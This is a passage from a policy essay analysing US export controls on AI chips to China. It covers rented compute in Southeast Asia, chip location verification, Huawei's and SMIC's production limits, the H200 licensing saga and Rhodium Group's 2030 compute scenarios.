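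The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States. National Law Review (2026) explains that chips in an American data center have not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent them without a license under this rule. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. Congress has considered a bill called the Remote Access Security Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the bill would bring some foreign use of American data centers under export controls. Cloud companies would then have to check their customers' identities. American authorities would probably find these checks easier to enforce at home than in Malaysia.

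### How much delay the rule could buy

ChinaTalk modeled how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given level of compute for frontier training, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the headline figure of six months would require stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

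A simpler calculation gives a result of similar size. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow by a factor of 1.9, from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents, by the end of 2027. If Chinese developers suddenly lost a third of their frontier compute and the rest kept growing at that rate, they would need about seven and a half months to recover the loss.

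The delay in what Chinese models can do would be shorter. Losing a third of its compute makes a follower's compute disadvantage 1.5 times as large, which adds only about two months to its lag under the formula used earlier for Chinese models. Distillation could shorten that delay further. ChinaTalk also warns that Chinese efforts to steal American weights and methods may intensify once renting becomes harder.

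Companies began to react before the deadline for existing operators. Oracle had already canceled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers are reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that planned to provide Nvidia chips to ByteDance. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. These reactions suggest that the threat of penalties deters banks and large cloud companies, which have a lot to lose in the United States, but they are weaker evidence of how it affects small intermediaries.

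### Doubts about legal authority and enforcement

WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 export control act lets BIS impose every part of the rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers over cloud services, but the bill has not become law. BIS has required licenses to ship chips for years, and it has clearer legal authority to do that than to require a license from a data center that only changes its customers. BIS argues that a prohibited change of use is itself a transfer.

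BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 headquarters rule. It now says the rule always covered chips exported for a data center where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it has told companies that violated the rule to report themselves. Those companies have a reasonable complaint. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS confirmed that the rule applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) adds that the same guidance did not require bona fide data centers to stop using chips they already had.

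Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the law. BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Commerce Department has to enforce a rule it did not write. BIS will review applications case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that BIS has published no factors for deciding applications from data centers with Chinese customers. If officials approve most of these, Chinese companies will legally keep access to most of the chips they now rent.

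China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls. Malaysia and its neighbors have their own reason to resist strict enforcement, because Chinese companies have been the largest customers of data centers in Southeast Asia. One Singaporean group told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

### Verifying where chips are

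Supporters of the controls want a way to verify where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification and sellers to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted.

One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

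d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. A reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds comes from a chip at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. Slow networks make the estimate less precise, but they can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

Location checks would help against smuggling because an inspector could identify missing chips without visiting every data center. But they can't show whether a chip in Johor is rented by a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer, so checks on customers would still be necessary. Chips already in China would be hard to bring into such a system. Even for the H200s that Washington has agreed to license, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the license conditions are difficult to audit after delivery.

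Nvidia has reportedly started requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use tracking software if they want to become official partners. It has also reportedly told partners worldwide to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, though Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. Existing leases are exempt from the 51 percent rule, and a partner could meet it while still renting far more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

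### What partial leakage does to the argument

The third premise is false if it means that governments can keep all advanced chips out of a rival's hands. The low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about 40 times the 7,300 H100s that the hypothetical attack on 100,000 networks would need when memory is the limit. China's security services could get 7,300 from existing stocks, however strictly BIS enforces its new rule.

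The premise holds up much better if governments only have to keep a rival's compute well below what it would otherwise buy. Suppose the United States has 16 times China's compute, and rented and smuggled chips make up about 44 percent of the Chinese total. Without those chips, the ratio would be about 29, and the lag formula would give a US lead of 16 months instead of 13. On these assumptions, leakage has shortened the lead by about three months but left most of it intact. The real reduction could be larger if rented chips are especially useful for training, or smaller if China would have replaced the missing chips with its own.

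Chinese companies rented chips openly from large data centers for years while the United States allowed it, so the volume of rentals mostly reflects American policy rather than an inability to stop them. Smuggling is better evidence of what governments can prevent. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, and smuggling could grow if the new rule pushes more buyers toward the black market.

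A government can also end a rental but can rarely recover a smuggled chip. This gives Washington some reason to tolerate rentals it can monitor, as long as it is prepared to cut them off. If the February deadline passes and the large Johor sites keep serving the same customers without licenses, the main obstacle will be enforcement, since officials already know where those chips are.

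## China's own chips and the case for selling American ones

Chip controls work only until the target country can make enough good chips of its own. Analysts disagree about how soon China will do that, and about whether the controls delay it or speed it up by pushing companies that can't buy from Nvidia toward Chinese suppliers.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei, which makes phones and telecommunications equipment, is also China's leading designer of AI chips. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and expects its chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Nvidia's chips are improving faster, so its best one may be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

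Two other estimates come from people who want to keep the controls. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, calculated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. He deliberately assumed very high production, starting with 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. The Institute for Progress, which also favors tighter controls, estimated Huawei's 2026 production at only 1 to 2 percent of the American total. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cited that figure when he asked senators for stricter laws. Epoch AI mainly tracks trends in AI, and its figure is close to the others, so political views probably explain little of the result.

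Critics of the controls tend to cite Huawei's growth instead. *Two Can Play at That Game*, a pseudonymous commentary (Jordamøn, 2026), reports that Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of its new 950PR chips by the end of 2026 and expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. At half an H100 each, those chips would equal about 375,000 H100s. Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia.

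Other Chinese designers add to the total but partly compete with Huawei for the same factories. Cambricon, the best known of them, wanted to more than triple its output in 2026. In *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025), TrendForce doubted that Cambricon could get enough manufacturing capacity.

### Factories and memory

Most of that capacity belongs to SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer. It has no extreme ultraviolet machines and relies on older ones. This lowers its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Center for a New American Security estimate of 26 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometer chips, against 90 percent at TSMC.

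A standard wafer has room for about 75 chips of 700 square millimeters. At a 26 percent yield about 20 work, and at 90 percent about 68 do, so SMIC has to process about three and a half times as many wafers for the same number of good chips. An Ascend processor also takes about eight months from bare wafer to finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

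Analysts have sometimes underestimated what a customer without alternatives will accept. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and concluded in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC's newest process would not be viable for data-center chips, because defects affect large chips more than small ones. According to Heffernan's account of Epoch AI's research, SMIC uses that process for the Ascend 950 anyway.

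Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country made under 20,000 wafers, apparently also per month, in early 2026. The reported goal is 100,000 within one to two years.

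Even 20,000 wafers a month, at 20 working processors each, would yield 4.8 million processors a year. Huawei's 910C joins two processors in one package, so that would be enough for 2.4 million 910Cs, several times Huawei's target. Phone processors use some of the wafers, but a wafer shortage alone doesn't seem to explain why Huawei makes so few AI chips.

Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck. Washington has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024, so Huawei needs a domestic supplier. CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

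That yield could improve quickly. A stack of eight memory chips works only if every layer does. If defects occur independently in each layer and 82 percent of layers are sound, about a fifth of the stacks (0.82^8) will work. If 95 percent of layers were sound, two-thirds of the stacks would work, more than tripling the supply of memory from the same factory.

### How long China would need to catch up

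If Huawei's output is a fraction s of Nvidia's, and its yearly growth factor is k times Nvidia's, the two match after t years, where

t = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln k

Suppose Nvidia doubles its output each year and Huawei quadruples its own, making k 2. Huawei would catch up in 4.6 years if it started from 4 percent, and in 6.6 years if it started from 1 percent. If k were 1.5, Huawei would need 7.9 or 11.4 years. McGuire's figures imply that k is currently below 1, and at that rate Huawei would never catch up. Even if China's yearly production caught up, its total stock of chips would still trail for some time.

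Growth in China's chipmaking depends heavily on machines it still buys abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of the type. These are the most advanced lithography machines below extreme ultraviolet. In the same piece, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new think tank, says his research suggests that if these imports continue, China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. He wants to ban exports of the machines to China, which he thinks could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s.

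China has not yet replaced these machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced one in 2023, but Heffernan cites a report that no factory has ever used it.

The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Market share is a poor measure of how many chips these companies can make, because their share would rise even with flat production if Nvidia sold fewer chips in China.

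### How denial might defeat itself

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the controls give Huawei a protected home market. According to IBTimes UK, he told House members in December 2026 that Chinese companies could use that market to develop competing products and their own technical standards, then expand abroad. He thinks Washington made this mistake with 5G networks. In 2025, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, defended sales of weaker chips with similar reasoning.

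The mechanism is plausible because customers who can't get Nvidia chips pay for Huawei's next design and find the faults in its software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and have little reason to switch while they can buy Nvidia's chips. Once they switch, they may not come back. As long as Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Washington can threaten to cut them off. Louis-Vincent Gave of the financial firm Gavekal compared this to a drug dealer's strategy to "hook" the customer, The Korea Times reports.

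Paul Triolo of the Asia Society would go further and lift the controls on memory chips altogether, according to an Asia Society essay that opposes him. He would also redefine "advanced" chips so that the rules covered only the best. But selling memory to China would remove the most important limit on Huawei's production, so the proposal is hard to defend as a way of holding Huawei back. It might make sense to someone who thinks the damage to American and allied companies outweighs the benefits of the controls.

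Huang also worries about revenue. He has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and chip companies pay for research out of sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule on rented chips might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue the next year. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, losing China does little to reduce the money it has for research. That could change if demand elsewhere fell.

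Huawei's chip shortage weakens Huang's argument that the ban helps the company by protecting its home market. Huawei mainly lacks memory and good processors rather than customers. If it can already sell every chip it makes, an extra Nvidia sale in China doesn't reduce Huawei's sales. Huang's argument is stronger about the future, because investors are more willing to fund new factories if they expect the ban to last.

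### The case for continued denial

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have built a chip industry anyway. The Asia Society essay dates the drive for self-sufficiency to 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Feith points to high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, industries where China succeeded without comparable American controls. These examples show that China can build an industry without being spurred by an embargo, but they don't rule out that an embargo adds to the effort.

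Beijing can also guarantee Huawei a market even without US export controls. Its regulators have told new data centers that receive state funds to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. Allowing more Nvidia sales to China would not win those customers back.

Supporters of the controls have better evidence on equipment. Feith says American cooperation with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and SMIC's poor yields are a direct result. But he concedes that the other equipment controls are loose. American companies still sell to China through loopholes, such as exporting from abroad, and Dutch and Japanese companies sell it tools, parts and repairs.

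Selling China chips and selling it chipmaking machines are separate decisions. A government could allow sales of finished chips to weaken Huawei's market while still blocking sales of the machines needed to make more. In June 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the equipment controls crucial, six months after his administration had agreed to allow sales of H200 chips to China.

The last argument against selling is that chips sold to China help companies that compete with American ones. The Asia Society essay argues that Chinese developers can serve customers around the world without Nvidia's best chips, but need a great many decent ones. When demand overwhelmed Zhipu's servers after the release of its GLM 4.7 model, the company cut new daily sign-ups for its programming service to 20 percent of the previous number. More H200s would ease such shortages and free some of Huawei's chips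 for export. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, wrote in January 2026 that China would need many years to build its own industry and that sales would give it "a big boost during that time".

### Beijing's refusal of the H200

American policy has changed often enough to give both sides some evidence. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to sales of the far more powerful H200.

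The BIS rule of January 15, 2026 set the conditions for case-by-case review, including a cap on sales to China at half of sales to American customers. Exporters must also certify that making the chips won't take factory capacity from American customers, and list remote users from China and seven other places, such as Russia and Iran. Separately, the US government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

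According to a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia a draft of those conditions, and Nvidia passed it to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that nobody has established whether the department adopted any of the edits.

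Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). By May, Washington had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. But Chinese customs officers had been told in January to block H200s, and by April Nvidia had still earned nothing from them in China, according to Jordamøn.

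Nvidia did later sell $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China, in the quarter that ended on October 25. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reports relayed in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

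An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could do more arithmetic than all 750,000 of the 950PRs Huawei planned to make in 2026. Beijing was holding back a great deal of compute during a shortage, which counts against the idea that China would stay dependent on Nvidia if Washington allowed it to.

Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American chips. Jordamøn makes this argument, noting that nobody can plan a supply chain around access that Washington revokes and restores on a political timetable. Beijing refused the H200 after more than three years of controls, so the refusal can't show what it would have done without them. Feith suggests other motives for the refusal. Some officials may want to force companies to buy from Huawei, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or already getting better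 ones by smuggling and renting.

China can also choose how many H200s to let in. It could admit just enough to cover what Huawei can't supply, and the small deliveries to internet companies fit that approach. If Beijing sticks to it, American sales will add to China's compute without taking orders away from Huawei, so they won't do much to slow it.

### The turn toward tighter control

Policy changed again in November 2026. Huang resigned after leaks about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling. BIS issued the rule on rented chips within days. On November 17, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China, but she gave no reason. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group.

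At President Trump's urging, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after announcing his resignation. Huang then spent nearly 12 hours answering House members' questions on December 1. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

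Congress is considering bills that would make the controls harder to reverse. Under the AI Overwatch Act, both chambers would have 30 days to review a license for advanced chips and could block it, much as they can with arms sales. Esposito and Sergi write that BIS would have to refuse licenses for anything more powerful than the H200. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop supplying and repairing chipmaking machines in China. Neither bill had become law by early December.

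A permanent ban would end the policy uncertainty that has existed since 2025, but it would also assure Huawei's investors that Nvidia won't return, which is the result Huang warns about. Making the ban permanent is therefore riskier if China can still buy the machines it needs to expand chip production.

### What China can withhold in return

China dominates the processing of minerals that electronics and weapons makers need, including rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. It has used this position to change American policy. In 2025 BIS wrote an "Affiliates Rule" that would have extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by a listed one. According to Feith, the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation, so listed companies can keep buying through subsidiaries that BIS hasn't listed by name.

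After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. The risk of retaliation is a different objection from Huang's. It would apply even if the controls slowed Huawei as planned, because a shortage of magnets could stop American factories within months, while the benefits of a lead in compute take years to arrive. But Mukherjee, in *How the US and China are pursuing policies*, observes that either country would invite a devastating response if it used its power fully.

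ChinaTalk's discussion of lithography suggests that a gradual, long-term restriction may be less likely to provoke another crisis over rare earths than a sudden one. But a gradual restriction also gives Chinese factories time to stockpile machines, as BIS feared in 2022.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group modeled both policies, comparing the installed compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. Rhodium ran each scenario with both a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production.

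The table gives the American advantage in each case. The months in brackets come from the earlier lag formula.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7x (9 months) | 5x (8 months) | 3x (5 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12x (12 months) | 17x (14 months) | 5x (8 months) |

Strict enforcement gives the United States the larger lead whether Chinese production expands strongly or weakly. The self-defeat objection is that enforcement itself causes the strong expansion. If that is entirely right, strict enforcement leads to strong production and a deal leads to weak production, and on Rhodium's figures the American advantage in 2030 is 5x under both policies. Even complete success for Huawei would therefore only cancel the gain from enforcement by 2030, after several years in which the American lead was larger.

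The two versions of 5x would have different long-term effects. Under strict enforcement, China would have a large chip industry of its own, probably still growing, and Washington would have little left to withhold. Under a deal, much of China's compute would still be in data centers run by American companies, which could cut off access. Anyone who cares mostly about the 2030s therefore has more reason to want the deal than the table indicates, provided that Beijing would let its companies stay dependent, which its treatment of the H200 makes doubtful.

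Both scenarios also assume that Washington blocks chip smuggling and unregulated chip renting. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, partly because the White House fears retaliation. That might combine the drawbacks of both, restricting China enough to push it toward Huawei while leaving enough gaps to keep its developers supplied.

Rhodium's ratios are well below some other estimates, largely because analysts count different things. In October, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria put American compute at more than 30 million H100-equivalents and Chinese-designed chips in China at about 1 million, a ratio of 30. Counting nearly a million rented chips on China's side halves the ratio to about 15, close to the Institute for Progress's 16. But ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, implies a total of about 6 million for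 China, which would lower the ratio to 5. Estimates of China's compute today therefore differ about as much as Rhodium's best and worst outcomes for 2030.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Memory yields are probably the most useful indicator to watch. If CXMT still has to discard most of its stacks in 2028, Huawei will remain a small producer however many customers it gains from the controls. If yields rise to two-thirds, SMIC's wafer output becomes the next limit, and the supply of lithography machines matters more. If the Netherlands and Japan agreed to stop selling and repairing those machines, Rhodium's weak case would become more likely.

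Neither fact would show whether selling chips slows Huawei down. Researchers need to know what happens to Huawei's orders and to investment in Chinese factories when Nvidia's chips become available. Past reversals help little, because Beijing limited the imports before they could affect orders or investment. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would make a better test. If Beijing let them in and Huawei then had trouble selling its chips, or SMIC postponed new production lines, Huang's argument would be much stronger. If Chinese companies bought the H200s and all of Huawei's output as well, the sales would only have given them more compute.
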